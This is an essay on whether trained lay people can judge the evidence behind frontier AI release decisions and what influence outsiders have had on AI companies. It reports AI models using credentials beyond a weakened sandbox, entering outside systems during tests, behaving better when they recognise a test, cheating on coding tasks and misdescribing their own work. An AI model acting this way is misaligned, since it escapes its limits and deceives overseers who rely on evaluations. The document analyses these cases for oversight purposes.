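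## Can a trained lay person judge the evidence behind a frontier AI decision?

Suppose an AI company showed the school nurse everything its executives see before they release a model. In late 2026, she would have at least four kinds of document to read: the company's safety framework, reports on its capability evaluations, a system card summarising the results for one model, and a risk report. In the risk report, the company argues from the results and its safeguards that the remaining danger is at a certain level, such as "low".

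Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is typical of the evidence a lay representative would have to judge. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), but not new ones (CB-2). The company also reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. These conclusions determine which safeguards the model needs, and each rests on tests that take many pages to describe.

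Risk reports are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims, several of which have their own sub-claims. Important facts can be easy to miss in such a document. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* picked out one of them, a gap in the safeguards that had lasted eleven months. Anyone could ask how that gap happened, but they would first have to find it in the report.

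### Three different judgements

The nurse would have to decide whether a test was sound, what its result implies about risk, and whether that risk is acceptable. A dispute from earlier in 2026 shows how much technical knowledge each judgement requires.

In February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Most of the company's tests for this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The main survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%,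 so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

METR found other faults in the survey. Employees could see from its title and introduction that its purpose was to help rule a danger in or out, and they were asked in one table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". When five employees gave answers that implied a higher risk, Anthropic contacted only those five. Four then chose the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered directly.

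A lay member could have spotted all these faults, because they are faults in a questionnaire. But she would have needed to see the questions, which Anthropic had given to METR privately.

The inference from the survey to the risk was more technical. METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for example if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Seeing that gap takes some knowledge of how AI research works. METR itself did not investigate whether AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity, because it lacked expertise in those fields. It eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

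Specialists have no such advantage in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic's filters block some harmless questions about biology and security along with dangerous ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the filters on Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those on the previous version. The company says the new filters are as robust as the old ones. If so, there was no trade-off. If they are slightly weaker, somebody has to weigh fewer blocked questions for students and researchers against a small extra chance of disaster. The nurse's opinion on that is worth as much as an engineer's, though she would still need an engineer to tell her how much weaker the filters were.

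### A worked example: 3.1% against 39%

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards and offered only to approved organisations. Before the release, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

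The nurse could first ask how many scenarios there were. The table below uses invented totals that fit both percentages. Its ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate 95 times in 100.

| Scenarios per model (illustrative) | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4 incidents: 1.2% to 7.8% | 50 incidents: 31% to 48% |
| 1,280 | 40 incidents: 2.3% to 4.2% | 500 incidents: 36% to 42% |

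With either total, chance could not explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. But with the smaller total, the true rate could be more than twice the reported one. Neither total is large enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5, because a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 points would require about 120,000 scenarios per model.

These calculations assume that the scenarios are independent. If Anthropic had run 20 basic situations 64 times each, the test would provide much less information than one with 1,280 separate situations, so the nurse should also ask how different the scenarios were. Real samples can also be small. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with an interval from about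 11% to 35%. All 43 runs came from the same evaluation.

She would next consider how realistic the tests were. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and Mythos 5.2 seems to recognise tests often. Anthropic had an AI system look for signs of this inside the model during a separate set of behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card barely indicates whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

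The effect could be large. If Mythos 5.2 recognised the sandbox test in half the scenarios and always behaved well in those, its rate in the other half would be about 6%. If it recognised nine scenarios in ten, its rate in the rest would be 31%, not far below the overall figure for Mythos 5.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that supports this worry. Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming task 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one artificial task, so the exact figures may not apply to other tasks. Even so, the nurse would have good reason to ask Anthropic to repeat the sandbox test with scenarios copied from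 its employees' real work.

A lay member could also ask what rate would have stopped the release, and whether anyone had written it down before the test. Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar problem with Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the system card. The scores rose a little and Anthropic decided that they had not risen enough, but readers could not tell what score would have been enough. Mowshowitz calls such assessments "a function of vibes", though usually good ones. Anthropic's August report describes changes to two thresholds, for automated AI research and for new weapons. A lay member could ask how the latest models would have fared under the old thresholds.

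Anthropic chose the sandbox test and ran it. Outside work by METR (2026) on the same model, Mythos 5.2, addressed a different question, how well it could do AI research. METR was unpaid, had remote access to the model and some information from the company, and let Anthropic edit its summary before approving the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

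The nurse could raise all of this after a decent course, but she couldn't check the answers alone. She would not know whether the tested version was the one the company released, whether the scenarios resembled the most dangerous uses, or whether the software that counted incidents had missed some. Specialists also struggle to check the software's results. When peralice first looked through Fable 5.2's results, the grading software seemed to have wrongly flagged the model for cheating. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

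Checking also requires the raw records. After Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, it assured Congress that its normal safeguards would have prevented this. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. The nurse should therefore treat some of the company's answers as unverified until her committee's own auditor has checked them.

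### Can lay people judge a technical argument?

If the nurse can't check the evidence herself, she could listen to two specialists argue about it. AI researchers have studied this arrangement since 2018, when Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two systems argue opposite sides, because each would have a reason to expose the other's errors.

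Early experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments for two possible answers to a hard question about a text. The arguments did not help people answer correctly, and neither did adding a round of rebuttals in a later version.

Longer, interactive debates helped judges choose the right answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could show the judge quotations from it, and the judge could ask them questions. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and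 colleagues used AI models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help.

An AI company that briefs its own committee is like the single adviser. The experiments suggest that the nurse would do better if someone with equal access to the evidence were assigned to argue against the release. At present, nobody on such a committee would have that role unless the committee created it.

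In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues studied questions closer to public life. People judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking to either one AI adviser or two who argued opposite sides. Debate raised their accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over a single adviser. It helped people with mainstream views more than sceptics, although some sceptics moved towards the right answer.

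Nearly all of these questions had a known answer, and in the reading experiments a quotation could often settle the matter, but no quotation will show whether a 3.1% rate in a weakened sandbox means that a model is safe. Debate can also fail when the argument is long. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described how a dishonest debater could build a case from many plausible steps, and an honest opponent might be sure that the conclusion was wrong but unable to find the bad step. A weak step could go unnoticed in the same way in a risk report with eight claims and many sub-claims, even if everyone who wrote it was honest.

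The gap in ability between the overseer and the system also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) used contests between AI models to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a much stronger system. The estimate was about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other kinds of contest. The overseers were AI models rather than people, so the figures don't transfer directly to a committee, but they suggest that debate works better than the other three and is still unreliable.

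### Juries

Courts have relied on lay jurors for centuries, and jurors' record is better than their critics often assume. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided roughly 3,500 criminal jury trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them. They disagreed about as often when the evidence was easy as when it was difficult, which suggests that misunderstanding was not the main cause. But most of those trials had little technical evidence, and the judges weren't scientists either.

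Experiments with scientific testimony are less reassuring. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a case about whether a chemical had caused an illness. Jurors believed an expert with impressive credentials more when he used complicated language, but credentials made no clear difference when he spoke simply. People who cannot follow an argument tend to judge the person making it, and an AI company can send experts with impressive credentials.

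Adding a second expert doesn't necessarily help lay people judge the first expert's evidence. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, Levett and Kovera (2008) varied the quality of a scientific study that an expert described to mock jurors, and in some versions added an opposing expert who explained the study's weaknesses. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the first expert whether the study was good or bad. One likely reason the debate experiments had a different result is that their judges could question both sides and look at quotations from the source, while the mock jurors could only listen.

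Jurors who are allowed to question witnesses seem to use the chance well. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond et al., 2006) covers more than 800 questions that jurors submitted in 50 civil trials in Arizona, which allows them. Many jurors were trying to clarify testimony or check one witness's account against another's. The Cambridge residents questioned their 35 or more witnesses in much the same way.

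In *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans and colleagues, 2011), 480 people from a Delaware jury pool watched a mock trial with conflicting testimony about DNA. Those with more schooling and more courses in science and mathematics understood the testimony better. This mildly supports the case for training, although people who choose science courses may already have found such material easier.

The nurse would have more time than a juror and could learn from one case to the next. But jurors can correct one another's mistakes, and she would lack that help. In a room with eight specialists, she might have nobody to ask whether they were confused too.

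### Do AI specialists predict better than skilled generalists?

A release decision is partly a forecast, so it matters whether specialists are better at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts, some of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier contests. They argued in teams for months and had an incentive to persuade one another. According to *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the typical AI expert still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

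The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared some of their shorter-term forecasts with what happened and found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the two groups. Both expected much slower AI progress than occurred. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%.

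The specialists were more accurate on their own subject but still badly wrong. Their greater accuracy about AI's abilities also doesn't prove them right about extinction, because people who did well on the short-term questions did not clearly favour either view of the long-term risk.

Biologists have made a similar mistake. The same institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problems (*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025). The typical answer was after 2030, but another group's tests suggested that a model had already done it by April 2025. The experts also thought such a model would raise the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that good safeguards would lower it to about 0.4%. A committee could use these estimates to compare safeguards, but it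 should remember how far off the same people were about the date.

This does not make the nurse a good forecaster. Superforecasters are identified by forecasting more accurately than thousands of other people, and most lay members would not qualify. A committee could sensibly collect forecasts from both groups, track their accuracy, and ask the nurse what to do about the risk that remains.

### When the experts disagree

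Experts already disagree about whether Anthropic's models have crossed its thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had in July. METR, which had unusually wide access to internal data, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's measure for that threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of research. By Mowshowitz's account, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold.

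One reading is that disputes like this leave lay members without reliable guidance. If METR and Anthropic can reach different conclusions from much the same records, the nurse has no independent way to tell who is right. She might side with the more fluent speaker, as the mock jurors did, or decide that nobody knows and go along with the company. A company could exploit this by finding one friendly expert to dispute every awkward result.

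The other reading is that the experts disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable, which isn't a purely technical question. Both sides may accept that the best estimate is 1.9 and that the true figure could be 3, but they would still have to decide whether an early-warning threshold counts as crossed when it might have been, or only when it certainly has been. That depends on how bad a missed warning would be compared with a false alarm.

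The second reading fits the threshold dispute well, but it can't explain every disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. Afterwards, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%. These are different beliefs about what will happen, so sharing the same values would not close the gap. However, the two groups' estimates of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years were much closer, at roughly 40% and 30%, which suggests that much of their argument was about speed.

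A lay member can find out whether experts disagree about the facts or about how much danger to accept by asking each of them what result would change their mind. If they name a test, the committee can wait for it or pay for it. If they agree about every likely result and still disagree about the release, they disagree about how much danger to accept, and the lay member can vote on that with some confidence.

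### Asking an AI for help

An AI assistant could make the reading manageable. It could explain terms, find every mention of a safeguard in 186 pages, recalculate a confidence interval, compare this year's thresholds with last year's, and look up what the company promised two years ago. Scientists like Iris Long taught the AIDS activists, and an assistant could help teach lay members at any hour. It might help them towards interactional expertise, although talking to a model is not the same as spending time with the people who do the work.

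However, the companies under review make the best assistants. If the nurse used Claude to check Anthropic's risk report, she would be relying on the company's product to judge the company. Anthropic already does something similar in its August report, which includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company also depends on Claude to search its records. An automated search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three incidents in which models had got into outside systems. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which Anthropic found while preparing records for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

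No group of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so specialists and the nurse alike must rely partly on AI. But if a model tended to overlook a certain kind of bad behaviour, an AI reviewer from the same model family might overlook it too. The fourth incident was discovered because the company was preparing to show its records to outsiders, which is a good reason to involve them.

The nurse could use a rival company's model instead. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but all the leading developers benefit from lenient standards, and Anthropic is unlikely to want its confidential test results on a competitor's servers. The committee could keep the results private by running a downloadable model on its own computers. It could also have two assistants from different developers argue for and against a release, since people in the debate experiments did better with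 two opposing advisers than with one.

It would be easy to test how far each assistant can be trusted. The committee's auditor could plant a dozen errors in an old risk report, such as a wrong denominator or an unannounced change to a threshold, and count how many each assistant caught. The nurse could take the same test, first alone and then with the assistant's help.

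## What influence have outsiders had on AI companies so far?

Even if the school nurse could judge the evidence behind a release, her judgement would affect the release only if the company acted on it. Several AI companies have asked members of the public how their AI should behave, and some have given outsiders formal authority over executives.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles like the one Anthropic used to train its model Claude. Participants voted on short rules that others had proposed and could add their own. The researchers kept the rules with broad support, trained a small model on them, and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's list. The two lists overlapped by about half. In some areas the model trained on the public's list gave less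 biased answers. Landemore, a political theorist who promotes citizens' assemblies, takes this as evidence in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate.

The exercise also had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from the public's list about respecting disability rights. If the company would not have added it otherwise, this counts as meaningful influence. But Anthropic alone chose which principles to adopt, and it didn't have to explain why it left the others out.

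In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution. Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts. There is a reasonable case for this approach. The new document explains how Claude should reason about its values, and a thousand people can vote on short rules more easily than they can write a coherent essay, though they could still have commented on a draft.

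Anthropic has kept asking the public questions. Over one week in 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. More recently, it invited people to send in their hardest questions about AI and promised to show its work as it addressed them, but it did not promise to change anything.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to build a prototype for consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI followed it up in 2025, though nobody could have made it do so. It surveyed about 1,000 people around the world, compared their answers with its written rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules.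 It also explained why it had not adopted some of the changes that people seemed to want.

Meta ran its first Community Forum in 2022, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, about AI chatbots. Topics included how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences, and what data they should keep. Meta didn't have to adopt the results, and no known account links them to a particular change in its AI.

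All of these exercises count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, and none covered a decision about frontier AI development. Participants could say how a chatbot should treat them, but nobody showed them evaluation results and asked whether a model was safe enough to release.

### A county assembly on AI

Governments that simply invite comments on AI don't seem to do much better. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three such invitations, which drew 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Most of the Colombian submissions came from academics. Officials in all three countries gave little sign of having used the comments.

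In 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked randomly selected residents how the county government should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, this was the first American civic assembly on AI policy. The league ran the project through its programme Civic Genius, and five foundations helped pay for it.

The organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand, partly to reach people without a permanent address. They picked 40 people from those who replied, to reflect the county's mix of ages, races and neighbourhoods. *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 people came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations, although some accounts give the number as 40. The organisers offered each member $500 for about 40 hours' work over three weekends.

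Some members were AI professionals, and others weren't sure what a large language model was, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). They questioned computer scientists, law professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. One speaker, Al Hleileh, who runs Civic Marketplace, a company that works with local governments on procurement, noticed that members asked what happens to residents' data when a supplier is sold, and whether a resident would ever learn that an algorithm had influenced a decision. Hleileh's company helped to write the article that quotes him, so his praise is not neutral, but the questions are good and people can ask them without a computing degree.

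Of more than 50 proposals, 35 got the 80% of the vote needed to pass. The members wanted the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer emails, leave final decisions to humans, and audit each AI system as often as its risks require. A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace a whole department got 79%, one vote short of passing if all 29 members voted.

The assembly also recommended a permanent "human oversight board" of technical experts, community members and county employees. Mhindra Lukka, an assembly member, pointed out that new problems would come up after the assembly ended, and wanted the board to classify the county's AI systems by risk and plan the audits. The board's community members would have much the same job as the nurse, but they would be checking a county's software.

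The members had less access to the county than they wanted. They received a list of the AI tools it already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Nate Nehring, a council member who had sponsored the assembly, had suggested sending IT staff, but no county employee spoke to the members because the county executive's office wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected that they couldn't question the people they were writing rules for. An assembly can stay independent without this kind of isolation. The Cambridge residents questioned the scientists whose work they were judging and still came to their own conclusions.

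Some members also found the question too narrow. Jessica Rhodes said the facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres, which the organisers considered outside the assembly's remit. She and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

The Snohomish County Council voted 3–1 in 2025 to hold the assembly. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) reported that the council was expected to announce which proposals it would and wouldn't implement, and why. Assembly members were due to present their report on July 8, 2026, and a few days later *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition. Council member Jared Mead doubted that the council could adopt every proposal but said it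 would be "a disappointment" to file them away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*).

By early December, the county was not known to have adopted or rejected any of the assembly's proposals. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of a November online event with Mead and Nehring among the speakers, gives the number of proposals the assembly approved but mentions no action by the county. The assembly has yet to show any meaningful influence, though five months without a decision is not a refusal, since new rules take time to draft and need public hearings.

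### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than any of these participants. In 2023 a non-profit controlled the company, and the directors had a duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. On November 17 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

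The directors gave staff and investors few details. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Sutskever changed his mind and signed too. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back. Of the old directors, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

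Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that a law firm's review had found the dismissal did not result from concerns about product safety. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the directors had acted within their authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check either account against it.

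If Toner is right, the directors could not oversee a launch because they did not know about it. Even if she is wrong, they could not enforce their decision. The company's value depended on employees who could all leave at once, and the directors had no regulator or organised public supporting them.

A lay representative who used a veto against the staff's wishes could face the same threat. But delaying a release by two weeks is much less drastic than dismissing a chief executive, so employees would be less likely to resign over it, and some might even agree with her.

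### OpenAI's safety committee now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed its plans for about a year. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, and the Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Under the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general, the committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

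Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Its newest known member is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and says its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will stay out of model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

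Critics doubt that the Foundation really controls the business. During the attorneys general's review, the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the non-profit had been serving the company's commercial interests instead of restraining them. The present structure gives some grounds for concern, because Taylor chairs both boards. The Foundation also owns a large stake in the business, so a delay that hurt the company could leave the Foundation with less to give away.

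Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever used its power. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had halted or changed a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help it balance its public mission against profit. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. In 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now held a majority of the seven seats. The other directors include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and two of Anthropic's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei.

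Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One of the first trustees, Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's committee, which shows how small the pool of candidates can be. Later trustees have mostly come from outside AI. When Anthropic announced that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke was joining, the other trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a security think tank, and a former judge on California's Supreme Court. Trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors, but Anthropic says they consult the company first.

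According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on critical decisions and have a right to advance notice of some board actions that could significantly affect the business. It is unclear whether they see evaluation results before a release. Their only visible effect has been on who sits on the board. No known public record shows that the trustees, or the directors they appointed, changed a decision about a particular model.

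Critics complain most about secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic would have published the Trust's agreement unless its terms were embarrassingly weak. The Trust has since gained its majority on the board, which answers part of this criticism, but the agreement is still private. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but object that trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders keep "little-understood powers" to override them.

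Those powers may soon matter more. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the company plans to give its founders extra votes before it sells shares to the public. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, owns only about 2% of the company. These votes could help the founders protect Anthropic's mission from impatient investors. But if they also count when shareholders decide whether to override the Trust, the founders would gain influence over a body that exists partly to check them.

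Bernanke is an economist and Narasimhan trained as a doctor, so in the narrowest sense both are lay people about AI. Anthropic evidently doesn't believe that someone must be able to test a model to oversee a company that builds one. The nurse could use the same argument to claim a seat. But the trustees do not represent the public, and their reputations give them some protection, since newspapers around the world would report it if Bernanke resigned in protest. Anthropic could replace a school nurse almost unnoticed.

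### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can bind the company, but only on much smaller decisions. It mainly decides whether posts should stay on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, and has no say in whether Meta releases an AI model. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts and reply publicly to its wider recommendations, but it can reject those recommendations. The Board's members are mostly law professors, former politicians, journalists and human-rights advocates from many countries. Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back.

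Yoshino and Lemos, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by the Board. By the Board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations. That is a high share, although a company can partly adopt a recommendation and leave out the burdensome part.

One of the Board's first cases concerned a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms, which Instagram's software automatically removed in 2020 because it showed nipples. Meta restored the post after the Board took up the case, but the Board still ruled that the removal had been wrong and asked for better software. Meta later improved how its systems recognise posts about breast cancer. This influence was meaningful because its effects went well beyond one post.

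The Board also upheld Donald Trump's January 2021 suspension from Facebook but ruled that Meta could not leave it open-ended, and the company then set a limit of two years. Later that year the Board complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review. The Board depends on Meta for most of its information about the company, as the nurse would depend on an AI company.

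In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised the company for acting hastily, but it could not reverse the changes. Winning nearly every case matters less if the company can rewrite the rules the Board applies. An AI committee that checked each release against a safety framework would have the same problem if the company could raise the thresholds on its own.

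Yoshino and Lemos recommend standards that are hard for a company to change for its own convenience. They also want AI companies to set up bodies that have irrevocable funding and fixed terms and that publish their reasons, and to respond publicly to every decision those bodies make. They naturally think well of the model they work in, but concede that the Board is "far from perfect" and that overseeing AI raises different technical questions.

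### Which condition was missing?

| Case | What the outsiders had | What they lacked most |
|---|---|---|
| Company input exercises | Enough understanding to answer questions about values | Power, and access to test results |
| Snohomish assembly | Independence; about 40 hours to learn and discuss | Power, and access to county staff |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Understanding; the legal power to dismiss the chief executive | Access, by Toner's account, and power that could survive a staff revolt |
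| OpenAI's safety committee | Understanding; the power to halt a release | Independence from the business's fortunes |
| Anthropic's Trust | The power to choose most directors; no financial stake | Power over individual releases, and perhaps access |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings on posts; secure funding | Power over the rules themselves |

Ordinary members of the public took part only in the company exercises and the Snohomish assembly, where nobody had to follow their recommendations. The other four bodies consist almost entirely of prominent professionals. Their record can show how a company treats outsiders with authority, but not how it would treat a lay representative with the same authority.

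A lack of technical understanding doesn't seem to have been the main weakness in any of these cases. OpenAI's 2023 board included the company's chief scientist, and its decision was still reversed. A better training course for the nurse would not have prevented that, and it would not make Snohomish County act on the assembly's 35 recommendations.

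## Which frontier decisions could a lay seat handle, given their speed and secrecy?

Even a powerful seat would be of little use to the school nurse in frontier decisions that the company had to make within the hour, or where nobody could lawfully show her the evidence. Other frontier decisions leave months for discussion and involve few secrets.

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) sorts AI governance into four tasks by how fast people must act, how much specialist knowledge they need, and whether sharing the information would be dangerous. Xiyue would have citizens' assemblies say what society values and how much risk it will bear, and later review whether institutions behaved legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents. Officials would respond to emergencies, within limits an assembly helped to set.

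Xiyue's argument is about assemblies, but trained representatives can meet at short notice and sign secrecy agreements, so they could also help approve releases and review how a company uses its own models. The last column of the table is a judgement, since nobody has tried most of these arrangements.

| Task | Time available | Secrecy | Technical content | Value content | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
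| Setting acceptable risk in advance | Months | Low | Moderate | High | A citizens' assembly recommends and elected politicians decide |
| Approving a particular release | Days to weeks | High | High | Moderate | Trained representatives alongside specialists |
| Reviewing use inside the company | Continuous | Very high | Very high | Moderate | Specialists, who report to trained representatives |
| Responding to an emergency | Hours to days | High | Very high | High, but people can settle most of it beforehand | Specialists and officials, within agreed limits |
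| Judging afterwards whether the company kept the rules | Months | Moderate | Moderate | High | An assembly, or trained representatives who had no part in the original decision |

### Setting acceptable risk in advance

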